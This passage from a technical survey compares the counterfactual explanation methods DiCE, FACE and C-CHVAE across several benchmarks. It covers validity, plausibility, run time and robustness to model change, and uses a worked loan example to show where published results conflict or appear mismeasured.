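Stacking several such layers lets the flow represent more complicated shapes. The scores in the table come from a single layer fitted to the six records in the band. Years in the job have a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 2.9, and income varies around the fitted straight line with a standard deviation of 1.25. DiCE's income is three standard deviations above the line, which accounts for most of its low score. (Recording income in dollars would lower every score by ln 10,000, or about 9.2, so only differences within one data set are meaningful.)

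A density model can make the same mistakes as the generator whose output it scores. The badly fitted autoencoder discussed earlier led C-CHVAE to suggest (3.8, 5), although the nearest record is 1.9 away. The straight-line model scores this profile at −3.7, almost as high as the well-fitted suggestion at −3.6, because it also misses the bend in the data. It gives the real borrower at (8, 8) a lower score, −4.6. Because real people scatter around the average, a method that returns records can score lower than one that generates typical profiles.

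PPCEF has the clearest advantage in CEL, since it itself uses a flow to find likely counterfactuals. Two of CEL's developers, Furman and Zięba, also helped design PPCEF. C-CHVAE learns the distribution with a different kind of network, so it probably benefits less. CEL does not include FACE.

### Time and missing answers

If preparation takes T seconds and each search takes t, the average time for n people is

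$$t+\frac{T}{n}$$

Many comparisons report only t, the time per person, and leave out T, the one-time setup. CARLA's *Benchmarking* tutorial trains C-CHVAE's autoencoder before the timer starts, then reports an average of 1.52 seconds per person for 100 people from Adult-Income. If training took a minute, the full average would be 2.1 seconds per person for those 100 people but 61.5 seconds for a single applicant. Leaving out T is reasonable for a lender with many applicants, as long as the model and data stay the same. The time FACE takes to build its graph should then be left out too.

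Recourse Bench reports total running times, not averages per person. Its 255 seconds for DiCE on COMPAS with a neural network covers up to 50 people, or about five seconds each. The paper's discussion compares such totals with the instant feedback a loan website needs, which makes DiCE seem much slower than it is for one person.

A method that sometimes gives no answer can also look better than it is. FACE chooses its targets from approved records, so its validity should be 100% whenever it returns a counterfactual. On COMPAS, Ahmed and colleagues report 96% with a linear model and 84% with a neural network, because they count a missing answer as a failure. The average distance, however, covers only the people who received a valid counterfactual. If most people without a path are far from any approved record, FACE's average distance will be too low.

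### Four versions of DiCE

The DiCE library offers gradient, genetic, random and KD-tree searches. Only the gradient search minimises the published loss. According to the parameter descriptions in *DICE*, the documentation for CEL's version, the random and KD-tree searches do not use the weights for distance and diversity. The random search therefore has no DPP term. The genetic search uses both weights, but DiCE's source code describes it as similar to another method, GeCo.

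DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* notes that random sampling changes more features than the original search, and that the problem gets worse as the user asks for more counterfactuals. Markou and colleagues ran DiCE with random sampling, so their figures do not describe the published algorithm.

Run times differ even more. In InterpretML's examples, the random search took about half a second for one person, while the gradient search took seven to nine seconds per person in PyTorch and 93 seconds in TensorFlow 2. The random search had an easier task, since it looked for two counterfactuals instead of four, and it explained a random forest instead of a neural network. Both gradient searches looked for four counterfactuals for neural networks, so most of the tenfold gap between them probably comes from the software framework.

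In the CARLA paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues say that they ran DiCE with gradient descent and tried a grid of weights, but they report an average of 0.13 seconds per person on Adult-Income. DiCE's gradient search takes at least 500 steps by default, which would leave only about a quarter of a millisecond per step. They may have run the random search without saying so, though the time alone doesn't prove it.

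They also asked DiCE for only one counterfactual per person, as CEL's code does by default. With one candidate, the matrix K has a single entry, the candidate's similarity to itself. Its determinant is always 1, apart from a tiny constant that the original code, copied in the library relax, adds to the diagonal. The diversity weight therefore has no effect, and DiCE becomes a variant of Wachter and colleagues' method with a hinge loss. For the loan applicant, it would return (1, 6) alone. This setup can't test DiCE's main feature, but Ahmed and colleagues test it in a separate comparison that asks for up to five counterfactuals per person.

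CEL's published code for DiCE also declares no categorical features, so DiCE would treat occupation codes as quantities. It names the last input feature, instead of the class label, as the outcome. That error would probably stop the program from working, so the benchmark presumably used different code. One of the two functions in the published code explains only the first five people in the data it receives. The sample program in the CEL paper calls PPCEF's function of the same name. If the benchmark called the DiCE version, the DiCE results would cover only five people per test set.

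### FACE and C-CHVAE in the libraries

CARLA has two versions of FACE, one with an ε-graph and one with a k-nearest-neighbour graph. It leaves out the kernel density version, which is probably the best of the three when there are few features. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried a range of values and chose k = 50 for its balance of success rate and cost, and ε = 0.25 for its balance of yNN and cost. They therefore tuned FACE on some of the same measures that they report.

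Memory is also a constraint. A full table of distances between the 45,222 records in CARLA's version of Adult-Income takes about 16 gigabytes, which is all the memory of the computer used for the experiments. For the 150,000 records in Give Me Some Credit, it would take 180 gigabytes. CARLA's *Index* lists a setting for FACE called "fraction", presumably the share of records that go into the graph. Using a tenth of the records would cut the table to a hundredth of its size, but FACE would have fewer targets to choose from and longer steps between records.

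CARLA's common interface returns one profile per person and omits the path FACE found to reach it. CARLA's measures use only that profile, the factual and the other records, so they don't assess whether the path takes small, well-supported steps or crosses a gap.

DiCE and FACE may not have explained the same classifier in CARLA's tests, because DiCE needs a separate column for each category, while FACE needs a binary feature in a single column. Where methods required different formats, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained two classifiers with the same settings and used the same people for both. The classifiers should be similar, but they could still classify people near the boundary differently. CARLA also reduces every categorical feature to two values, the most common one and everything else, so the recommended change could be to become a "non-husband".

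The 2021 CARLA paper did not test C-CHVAE, but CARLA now includes a PyTorch version. Each of the five counterfactuals shown in the tutorial has one or two constraint violations. The published algorithm cannot produce such violations because it copies immutable features from the factual. Either the PyTorch version does not keep those features fixed, or the program counted rounding errors as changes.

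The CEL paper credits CEL's version of C-CHVAE to a 2020 paper by Karimi and colleagues on another method. This citation appears to be a mistake, because the documentation, *CCHVAE*, says the code follows the original C-CHVAE paper, and the description of a search with a variational autoencoder also fits that paper.

It is less clear how closely CEL's version of C-CHVAE follows the original. The documented settings include the network's layers, a KL weight of 0.3, five rounds of training, and 300 samples per search step, but not the number of clusters in the prior, a likelihood for each type of feature, or a list of immutable features. These omissions suggest an ordinary variational autoencoder with a single Gaussian prior, although the code could set some of these elsewhere. Several settings have the same names as in CARLA, so CEL probably adapted CARLA's version. If so, similar results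 for C-CHVAE in the two libraries would be weak evidence about the published method.

### Recourse Bench's checks

Ahmed and colleagues try to deal with such differences by checking each of their 27 implementations against the original paper. They first classify each attempt by the materials available to them.

| | Original data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Reproducible | Replicable |
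| New code | Robust | Generalizable |

These labels describe the materials, not the outcome, so a "reproducible" method may still fail to reproduce. The next step is to list the paper's main claims and test those that an experiment can settle. Where the paper gives exact numbers, a new result passes if it is within 15% of the original. They also calculate a coefficient of variation, which expresses the disagreement relative to the average:

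$$CV^*=\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|m|}$$

Here n is the number of results, m their mean and s* their standard deviation. For a method called APAS, one original score was 0.093 and the new one was 0.068. The difference is 27%, so the result fails, and CV* is 0.247. If one of two results is zero and the other is not, CV* is always 1.591, however small the difference. Several methods in the benchmark have 1.591 as their highest CV*, so a high CV* does not necessarily mean a large discrepancy.

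DiCE, FACE and C-CHVAE did not get this numerical check. Ahmed and colleagues class C-CHVAE as reproducible and its claims as partially verified, but they logged only that the program runs and records the intended measures, without precise figures from the original paper for comparison. They class FACE as generalizable because they had neither the original code nor the original data. They confirmed on a small artificial data set that FACE follows paths through a graph and reaches its targets, which shows that the mechanism works but not that it gives good advice on real records.

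DiCE, also classed as reproducible and partially verified, had the most informative check of the three. On COMPAS, it produced more varied sets than versions without the diversity term or with random starting points, and 96.5% to 100% of its profiles were valid. This agrees with Mothilal and colleagues' original result and adds to the doubts about the much lower validity that Bakir and colleagues reported for ordinary DiCE.

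## Results of the head-to-head benchmarks

Most comparisons leave out at least one of the three methods. In the 2021 CARLA paper, an early example, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested DiCE and two versions of FACE but not C-CHVAE. The table gives their results for a neural network.

| Data set | Method | yNN | Redundancy | Success | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | DiCE | 0.71 | 0.53 | 100% | 0.13 |
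| Adult-Income | FACE, ε-graph | 0.65 | 5.19 | 99% | 4.36 |
| Adult-Income | FACE, nearest neighbours | 0.60 | 5.11 | 100% | 4.31 |
| Give Me Some Credit | DiCE | 0.90 | 0.58 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Give Me Some Credit | FACE, ε-graph | 0.99 | 8.06 | 100% | 19.44 |
| Give Me Some Credit | FACE, nearest neighbours | 0.98 | 9.00 | 100% | 15.87 |

Here yNN is the share of a counterfactual's five nearest records that the model approves. DiCE scored higher than FACE on Adult-Income, even though FACE returns real records and aims for dense regions, which should raise its yNN. The true gap may be wider, because the program may have counted FACE's record as its own neighbour. If so, one of the five approvals was automatic, and the score of 0.65 for FACE's ε-graph version implies an average of only about 0.56 over the other four.

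The result does not hold for every classifier. With logistic regression on the same data, DiCE scored 0.58, between the ε-graph's 0.64 and the nearest-neighbour graph's 0.57. The result is also little evidence of realism. FACE stops at the approved record with the shortest path, and that record may well have neighbours that were refused. DiCE can overshoot into a region where the nearest records are all approved but far away. Capital gains could cause this on Adult-Income, where Panagiotou and colleagues found that they helped the prediction only at very high values and that 94% of DiCE's changes were to numerical features.

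FACE performed best on Give Me Some Credit, as expected. DiCE scored 0.90, which is no better than a random record would score, because nearly everyone in that dataset belongs to the favourable class.

The methods differ much more in redundancy, the number of changes that a person could undo one at a time without losing the approval. On Give Me Some Credit, which has ten features, the nearest-neighbour version of FACE averaged nine such changes. FACE replaces the applicant's whole profile with another person's, so nearly every feature changes, whether or not it affects the model's decision. FACE also took about 34 times as long as DiCE on Adult-Income and 69 times as long on Give Me Some Credit.

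### DiCE and C-CHVAE in CEL

Furman and colleagues published CEL, a benchmark covering 14 methods and 18 data sets, in July 2026. They used five-fold cross-validation and, for classification, averaged the results over logistic regression and a neural network. They did not include FACE.

DiCE changed the smallest share of features, but its counterfactuals had lower log-densities than C-CHVAE's. C-CHVAE had near-perfect validity, and its counterfactuals had a high log-density, meaning they were likely under a model of the data. They were also the third closest to the factual instance, behind those of CADEX and PPCEF. C-CHVAE balanced these measures better than in its original experiments, where it needed larger changes than its competitors, although those competitors were different methods.

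C-CHVAE took 11.70 seconds on average, compared with 474.4 seconds for CEGP, the slowest method. Furman and colleagues call C-CHVAE the fastest, but it was the fastest only among the seven methods in their plots. In their conclusion, they give a time of under one second for Wachter and colleagues' method. They don't state in the main text how many people the 11.70 seconds cover.

CEL includes SACE, which works from existing cases and is the closest method to FACE in the benchmark. SACE's counterfactuals were much farther from the factual instance than those of the other methods, and the paper concludes that SACE stayed closest to the data. FACE might show the same pattern, but this evidence is indirect.

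### All three on four data sets

Markou and colleagues ran all three methods in their September 2026 paper on FCx, using DiCE's random search and CARLA's versions of FACE and C-CHVAE. They tested them on three data sets. KDD-Census is a US census file with 41 features, similar to Adult-Income but larger. Folktables is a modern replacement for Adult-Income, and Law School records whether law students passed the bar exam.

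| Data set | Method | Validity | Features changed | Numerical distance | Average LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | DiCE | 93.8% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.03 |
| Adult-Income | FACE | 83.2% | 5.5 | 4.8 | 2.34 |
| Adult-Income | C-CHVAE | 100% | 6.3 | 3.4 | 16.14 |
| KDD-Census | DiCE | 97.5% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 1.35 |
| KDD-Census | FACE | 70.2% | 12.4 | 8.1 | 1.71 |
| KDD-Census | C-CHVAE | 48.4% | 19.7 | 7.7 | 1.12 |
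| Law School | DiCE | 55.0% | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.01 |
| Law School | FACE | 100% | 9.3 | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| Law School | C-CHVAE | 100% | 8.0 | 11.8 | 34.80 |
| Folktables | DiCE | 93.2% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.04 |
| Folktables | FACE | 100% | 5.2 | 4.1 | 1.06 |
| Folktables | C-CHVAE | 100% | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.00 |

DiCE changed the fewest features on all four data sets, which agrees with CEL. FACE usually required the largest numerical changes. No method had the best validity on every data set. DiCE had the highest validity on KDD-Census, where C-CHVAE failed more than half the time, but the lowest on Law School.

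These numbers are less reliable than they look, partly because the Law School test was probably very small. Four variants of FCx satisfied a pair of rules on that dataset in 89.19%, 90.54%, 91.89% and 94.59% of cases, which correspond to 66, 67, 68 and 70 out of 74. If the other methods were tested on a similar number of people, a few individuals could change a score by several points.

The DiCE row for Folktables also conflicts with another figure in the paper. DiCE changed 1.53 features per person on average, and 1.48 of those were categorical, so it changed a numerical feature, such as age, for at most about one person in twenty. That means 95% or more of its counterfactuals should have left people at least as old as before, but the paper reports only 8%. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the program measured something other than what the paper describes.

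### The conflict over C-CHVAE's plausibility

C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were among the most plausible in CEL, but in the FCx paper by Markou and colleagues they had by far the worst outlier scores on Adult-Income and Law School. Software differences are unlikely to explain this, because the FCx paper used CARLA's version of C-CHVAE and CEL's version appears to be based on it.

The measures differ in a more important way. Furman and colleagues compare each counterfactual with real data. Markou and colleagues define the local outlier factor (LOF) on the counterfactuals alone, so a profile counts as an outlier if it lies far from the other counterfactuals, relative to how far those lie from each other. (Their wording turns the usual ratio upside down, but they treat high scores as outliers, as is standard.)

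Such a score can be perfect for profiles that resemble no real person, and the loan example shows that it can also be poor for realistic ones. C-CHVAE sends all four refused people in the file to nearly the same place, just past the point where the band crosses the approval threshold. Its search is random, so the four codes might be 3.34, 3.35, 3.37 and 3.45. The decoded profiles would then run from (7.34, 5.01) to (7.45, 5.18), a range of about six weeks in the job and 1,650 dollars of income. Yet the last one has an LOF of 3.3, and the average for the four is about 1.6. LOF measures gaps only relative to one another, so even a trivial gap raises the score if the others are smaller. FACE would send all four people to (8, 6), and the LOF would be zero divided by zero.

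Something similar probably happened on Law School, where Markou and colleagues counted 17 outliers among C-CHVAE's counterfactuals. If the test covered 74 people and the other 57 counterfactuals had a normal LOF of 1, the outliers would need an average LOF of about 148 to produce the reported mean. They would then be roughly 148 times as far from their neighbours as those neighbours are from theirs, which is hard to achieve unless the neighbours are almost copies of each other.

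Zhang and colleagues' paper on TDCE, their diffusion method, provides independent evidence of such clumping. They ran CARLA's versions of C-CHVAE and FACE on four data sets and measured how far apart different people's counterfactuals were. C-CHVAE scored between 0.19 and 0.21 on all four. FACE scored 0.54, 0.74 and 0.83 on three of them, and 0.17 on Give Me Some Credit. C-CHVAE does not always produce such clumping, though. When Zhang and colleagues made one feature immutable, its score on Adult-Income rose to 0.72.

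The plausibility results, measured with IM1, are mixed. IM1 uses two autoencoders, one trained on people in the favourable class and one on people in the original class. The score is the first autoencoder's error in reconstructing the counterfactual profile, divided by the second's. A score below 1 means that the profile looks more like a typical member of the favourable class than of the original class.

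| Data set | C-CHVAE, IM1 | C-CHVAE, validity | FACE, IM1 | FACE, validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.57 | 99% | 0.91 | 85% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.14 | 77% | 1.18 | 86% |
| Adult-Income | 1.89 | 61% | 0.97 | 75% |
| Law school | 0.95 | 99% | 1.31 | 81% |

C-CHVAE did badly on Adult-Income here too, but this may reflect failed searches more than unrealistic profiles, so it doesn't clearly support Markou and colleagues. IM1 covers every counterfactual, including those the model still refuses, and a refused profile will naturally resemble the original class. C-CHVAE's IM1 was below 1 on the two data sets where nearly all its profiles were valid and above 1 on the two where many were not. FACE's IM1 of 1.31 on the law school data also shows the limits of the measure, since FACE returns real people.

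On balance, CEL's result is the better guide to whether valid C-CHVAE profiles resemble real people, because it compares them with real data. The LOF of 16.14 mostly reflects uneven spacing among the profiles. How C-CHVAE compares with FACE on this point remains open, since CEL does not include FACE and C-CHVAE scores better than FACE on IM1 for three of the four data sets.

### How a real record can be invalid

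FACE and C-CHVAE accept only profiles that the classifier approves, yet both often score below 100% on validity.

Scores on a single data set vary widely even when researchers use the same library. On Adult-Income, C-CHVAE's validity was 100% in Markou and colleagues' test, 99% in Panagiotou and colleagues' and 61% in Zhang and colleagues'. FACE's validity was between 94% and 100% in the CARLA paper, depending on the graph and the classifier, but 83% and 75% in the two later papers. All of these tests ran CARLA's code, so the variation must come from the settings, the classifier or the scoring.

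The most likely explanation is that the programs counted missing answers as failures, as Ahmed and colleagues did in Recourse Bench. One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they made one feature immutable, FACE's validity fell from 75% to 58% on Adult-Income and from 86% to 65% on Give Me Some Credit. Making a feature immutable removes edges from the graph, which leaves more people without a path but cannot turn an approved record into a refused one. However, validity barely changed on the other two data sets.

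The same effect could occur if FACE uses one classifier and the benchmark scores the result with another, because the two will classify some records near the decision boundary differently. Rounding or re-encoding a record as it passes through the library could also change its class. The published scores don't distinguish between these causes. The cause matters to an applicant, because receiving no advice is much better than following advice that leads to a second refusal.

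### A few large changes or many small ones

Panagiotou and colleagues compared DiCE and C-CHVAE on five financial and census data sets, using 1,000 people from each. The table shows the averages over the five data sets.

| | DiCE | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 93% | 97% |
| Share of categorical features changed | 18% | 29% |
| Share of numerical features changed | 85% | 100% |
| Total numerical distance | 2.12 | 0.43 |

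C-CHVAE changed more features than DiCE, but its numerical changes added up to only about a fifth as much. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the distance was 0.23 for C-CHVAE and 3.78 for DiCE. DiCE can therefore change fewer features but change a few of them by very large amounts. C-CHVAE's many small changes are not obviously better advice, since some of them probably come from the decoder's imperfect reconstruction and serve no purpose.

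The FCx results are consistent with C-CHVAE changing every numerical feature. Adult-Income and Folktables each have two numerical features, and on both datasets the total number of features C-CHVAE changed exceeds the number of categorical features it changed by exactly 2.00. The results don't confirm that its changes are small. C-CHVAE's numerical distance was slightly lower than DiCE's on Adult-Income and about the same on Folktables, but two and a half times as large on Law School. Different versions of DiCE may account for part of this, since Panagiotou and colleagues describe a gradient search, while Markou and colleagues used random search.

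The gradient search also seems to underuse categorical features. On Adult-Income, DiCE changed only 2% of them, although education and occupation often influenced the model's prediction. Panagiotou and colleagues traced the cause in one example run, for a feature with seven possible values. The gradient twice began to switch the category, but DiCE's penalty and the rounding after each step restored the original value. DiCE could therefore advise an applicant to work far longer hours when changing occupation would also have been enough.

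### Network traffic

Nearly all the benchmarks use data about people and money. But *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2025) tests the methods on records of network connections that a neural network had classified as attacks. A counterfactual here is a similar connection that the neural network would classify as harmless. It is meant to help security analysts see which properties mark an attack and write rules to block it, not to give attackers recourse.

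The study used three data sets with between 32 and 49 features, took 1,000 attacks from each, and repeated every test five times. The code came from CARLA, except for the study's own methods and two others programmed for the comparison. The table gives the results for the first data set, UNSW-NB15, which has 34 features.

| Method | Validity | Features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 99% | 33.2 | 2.14 |
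| FACE | 0% | 1 | 395.75 |
| C-CHVAE | 0% | 20.1 | 24.44 |

DiCE usually changes few features, but on this data set it changed nearly all of them. Its counterfactuals were also extreme outliers, with a log-LOF of 6.82, where an ordinary point scores about 0. On CIC-DDoS-2019, DiCE changed 3.8 features but found a valid counterfactual for only 4% of the attacks. On CIC-IDS-2017, it changed 3.6 of 49 features and found at least one valid counterfactual for every attack. Galwaduge and Samarabandu attribute the inconsistency to random perturbations, which suggests that they used DiCE's random search.

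This is also one of the few benchmarks in which DiCE generated a set of counterfactuals, ten per attack. On average, 8.6 of the ten were valid on UNSW-NB15 and 6.8 on CIC-IDS-2017, but almost none were valid on CIC-DDoS-2019. CARLA's version of C-CHVAE could return only one counterfactual per attack, so there was no comparison between sets.

The results in FACE's row can hardly come from the published algorithm. They changed exactly one feature every time, and all were invalid. The published algorithm returns real connections, which would rarely differ from an attack in exactly one feature, and its targets are valid by construction. Wachter and colleagues' method also scored 0% for validity on all three data sets. One possible cause is the coding of the classes. Pawelczyk and colleagues use class 1 for the desirable outcome, while intrusion data usually use 1 for an attack. A program that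 did not account for this would look for another attack, find one very close by, and fail every time. This is a guess, and it would not explain why C-CHVAE's search did not finish within a reasonable time on the other two data sets.

C-CHVAE's failure to finish is more informative, because its random search can take very long if few latent codes decode to harmless traffic. With many dimensions, the range of training codes it has to cover can also be enormous.

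Galwaduge and Samarabandu dropped FACE from the other two data sets because it took about five minutes per explanation. Their table lists 395.75 seconds, which is closer to seven minutes, and they say that a time may refer to one explanation or to a group. At 395.75 seconds per explanation, 1,000 attacks in five runs would have taken nearly 23 days, but if the figure covers all 1,000, each explanation took about 0.4 seconds.

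Zhang and colleagues measured far shorter times with the same library. FACE took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for 100 people, and C-CHVAE took 0.8 to 1.3. On Adult-Income, FACE took 0.016 seconds per person, compared with 4.36 in the 2021 CARLA paper. This 270-fold difference probably has much more to do with the size of the graph, and whether the timing included building it, than with faster hardware. None of these times reliably predicts what a lender would see, so a lender would have to time the methods on its own data.

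### DiCE against an exact method

The newest results for DiCE are in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* by Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026). They used 21 data sets with an average of 27 features and explained 3,755 predictions made by small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. They asked DiCE for one counterfactual per prediction and checked every counterfactual it returned against the model.

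DiCE returned a valid counterfactual for all 3,755 of the neural networks' predictions and for all but one of the tree ensembles' predictions. It changed an average of 2.1 features for the networks and 2.3 for the trees, and took less than half a second on average for both. Wachter and colleagues' method changed about 20 features and failed around one time in ten.

In the same comparison, Ignatiev and colleagues' own method used a solver that reasons exactly about the model. It finds a set of features that can be changed to reverse the prediction, and from which no feature can be dropped. For the trees, these sets averaged about 2.0 features, compared with 2.3 for DiCE. They are not always the smallest possible, and DiCE changed fewer features in 13% of cases for the trees and 20% for the networks. DiCE is therefore close to an exact method on this measure, at least when users don't ask for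 a varied set of counterfactuals or a realistic profile.

This is strong evidence that DiCE can find valid counterfactuals with few changes, and it suggests that the 55% on Law School and the 4% on CIC-DDoS-2019 came from particular data or settings. It is not evidence about the gradient search specifically. That search does not work on tree ensembles, which have no usable gradients, so DiCE must have used another search for at least half of the test.

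### Agreement, conflict and gaps

| Criterion | State of the evidence | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | Mostly agrees | DiCE changes the fewest in tests by Furman and colleagues and Markou and colleagues. The exception is UNSW-NB15, where it changed 33 of 34. |
| Numerical distance, DiCE and C-CHVAE | Conflicts | C-CHVAE is much closer in Panagiotou and colleagues' test. DiCE is closer on two of Markou and colleagues' four data sets, and the other two are nearly level. |
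| Numerical distance, FACE | Mostly agrees | FACE requires the largest changes on three of Markou and colleagues' four data sets. |
| Validity | Conflicts | Each method scores near 100% in some tests and below 60% in others, partly because of missing answers and software settings. |
| Plausibility of C-CHVAE | Conflicts, mainly because of the measure | High density in CEL. Poor LOF on two of four data sets, measured only among counterfactuals. |
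| Plausibility of DiCE and FACE | Conflicts | yNN favours FACE on Give Me Some Credit. On Adult-Income the order depends on the classifier. |
| Run time | Agrees on order for DiCE and FACE, conflicts on scale | DiCE is faster than FACE in both tests that time them together. FACE's times range from 0.01 seconds to several minutes per person. |
| Variety within a set | Missing for FACE and C-CHVAE | Most benchmarks request one profile, even from DiCE. |
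| Quality of FACE's paths | Missing | The benchmarks score only the final record. |
| FACE with kernel density weights, C-CHVAE with its mixture prior | Missing | The library versions leave out the first and appear to leave out the second. |
| Whether people can follow the advice | Missing | No benchmark follows anyone who tried. |

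## Stability when the model or the person's data change

Advice takes time to follow, and the lender may be using a different model by the time the applicant reapplies. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, distinguish this problem from two others: a person may follow the advice only approximately, and two nearly identical people may receive different advice. A method can handle one of these problems well and another badly.

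### Distance from the boundary and nearby data

Whether advice still works under a new model depends largely on how far the suggested profile is from the decision boundary and how much data surrounds it. The loan example can show these two effects separately. Suppose the lender replaces its model, income − 5, with one of the two models in the table. Both make the same decisions as the original on all seven records, but their decisions on the suggested profiles differ.

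| New model's score | DiCE, (1, 6) | DiCE, (3, 6) | FACE, (8, 6) | C-CHVAE, (7.33, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income − 5.5 | 0.5, approve | 0.5, approve | 0.5, approve | −0.5, refuse |
| income + 0.25 × years − 6.8 | −0.55, refuse | −0.05, refuse | 1.2, approve | 0.03, approve |

The first new model raises the income threshold by 5,000 dollars, and C-CHVAE's profile fails because it was right next to the old boundary. The second tilts the boundary by counting years in the job, and DiCE's profiles fail because no records near them constrain where the boundary can go. FACE's profile passes under both models, but only because the example uses models that classify every record the same way. A model trained on new data could reject the person at (8, 6), especially if that borrower had since defaulted.

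DiCE and FACE both have a built-in margin. DiCE's hinge loss pushes a profile to a logit of 1, which in the loan example leaves 10,000 dollars between the suggested income and the approval threshold. FACE's confidence threshold of 0.75 moves its target from (8, 6) to (8, 8), which leaves a margin of 30,000 dollars. C-CHVAE has no built-in margin, though its random search typically overshoots the boundary by about 900 dollars.

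These margins are not fully dependable. DiCE's loss encourages a margin but doesn't guarantee one, and the later step that reverses small changes can use it up. Margins in logits also depend on how steeply the model's score changes with its inputs. If the lender multiplied every score by four, its decisions would stay the same, but DiCE would stop at an income of 52,500 dollars instead of 60,000, and FACE would return (8, 6) again.

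### Equally accurate models

Lenders can often train several models that are about equally accurate but treat some individuals differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) argue that counterfactuals in regions where real data occur are more likely to remain valid across such models than the nearest counterfactuals are. They class C-CHVAE as a data-supported method and DiCE as a nearest-counterfactual method, and do not discuss FACE.

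Data support can require a larger change, but Pawelczyk and colleagues give an upper limit on the distance, assuming a perfect encoder and decoder:

$$c_D<2\,c_S$$

Here c_D is the distance to the data-supported counterfactual and c_S is the distance to the nearest counterfactual of any kind. The loan example breaks this limit. The nearest approved profile, just above (1, 5), is 2 from the applicant, but the nearest approved profile on the idealised decoder's line is 6.6 away, more than three times as far. The limit would hold if some approved, data-supported profile were no farther from (1, 5) than the applicant is, because that profile would be at most 2 + 2 from the applicant. No such profile exists in this example, because the point on the line closest to (1, 5) is the applicant's own profile, which is refused.

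Another bound concerns the cost of satisfying two models, f and g, at once. It assumes that a person's distance to the nearest profile that both approve is at most

$$\alpha\,\max\bigl(0,-f(x),-g(x)\bigr)^{\gamma}$$

where α and γ are constants that convert a shortfall in the score into a distance. From this assumption and similar ones, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive an upper bound on the average cost. It rises with each model's errors among the people it refuses, and with the average gap between the two scores, |f(x) − g(x)|, among people whom at least one model refuses. Overall accuracy does not enter directly, so two models with the same accuracy can still make recourse expensive if they score refused people very differently.

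For the loan applicant, satisfying both the original model and the one that counts years takes a change of at least 3.4, compared with 2 for the original alone. On the decoder's line, the distance stays at 6.6, because the profile that satisfies the original model already satisfies the other. Data-supported advice therefore loses nothing when the model changes, but it still requires almost twice as large a change as advice designed for both models. Designing advice for both requires knowing what the second model will be, which a lender usually doesn't. (A further proposition in the paper compares how exposed the two kinds of advice are to a new model. Its inequality appears to be reversed, since the loan example meets its condition and gives the opposite result.)

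Pawelczyk and colleagues generated counterfactuals for one model, then checked whether they remained valid for other models whose error was within 0.05 of the original's. They used the Give Me Some Credit and HELOC datasets and compared C-CHVAE with Growing Spheres and with AR, Ustun and colleagues' method for linear models. Some tests stayed within one type of model, linear or random forest, and others moved between types. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals remained valid most often for nearly all the models, but did slightly worse on HELOC when moving from a random forest to linear models. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals also required larger percentile shifts, as they had in the method's original experiments.

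One of the paper's examples suggests why they transferred well. A 36-year-old borrower had been 30 to 59 days late with payments three times and more than 90 days late four times. C-CHVAE set all the late-payment counts to zero, as is typical of people the model correctly approves. AR reduced the first count from three to two but raised the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to two. Most reasonable credit models would score a clean payment history favorably, whereas AR's suggestion relies on a quirk of one model. C-CHVAE's suggestion is still weak as recourse, since nobody can undo a late payment.

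The experiments do not separate the effect of data support from that of distance to the decision boundary. Clearing seven late payments may also have moved the borrower well into the approved region, and Pawelczyk and colleagues do not report how far the counterfactuals were from the boundary.

### Retrained neural networks

Stępka and colleagues tested DiCE and FACE on neural networks that they retrained with a different number of layers and neurons, on a resampled version of the same data, or from a different random starting point. For each data set and type of change, they checked 90 people's counterfactuals against 30 new networks, which gave 2,700 checks. The table shows the share of checks in which the counterfactual kept the favourable decision.

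| Data set | Method | New architecture | Resampled data | New random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | DiCE | 92% | 89% | 92% |
| Diabetes | FACE | 87% | 69% | 72% |
| Diabetes | Growing Spheres | 94% | 85% | 85% |
| HELOC | DiCE | 91% | 78% | 82% |
| HELOC | FACE | 83% | 72% | 72% |
| HELOC | Growing Spheres | 86% | 79% | 75% |

DiCE's counterfactuals remained valid more often than FACE's in all six comparisons, although FACE's were about twice as close to the training data. FACE also did worse than Growing Spheres every time, whereas C-CHVAE had generally done better than Growing Spheres in the multiplicity experiments. Being close to real data is therefore not enough to keep a counterfactual valid. FACE probably did worse because it often stops at a record near the decision boundary, where small changes in training can easily reverse the decision. DiCE's counterfactuals were farther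 from the person's original profile, so they may also have been farther past the boundary.

Stępka and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the most robust. For FACE, they varied the type of graph and the share of records in it, but they do not list the confidence threshold among the settings. A stricter threshold might well have narrowed the gap, but with larger changes or more people left without a path.

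A lender could also test its advice before giving it out. Stępka and colleagues' method, BetaRCE, trains a random sample of plausible replacement models and counts how many approve the suggested profile. If all 32 models in a sample approve, the lender can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such models would. Otherwise, BetaRCE searches outwards for a nearby profile that passes. Applied to Growing Spheres counterfactuals on the diabetes data, it raised survival under resampling from 85% to 94% and increased the average distance from the factual by about a fifth. The guarantee covers only the kinds of change the lender included in the sample, so a change in the economy or in lending policy could still make the advice fail.

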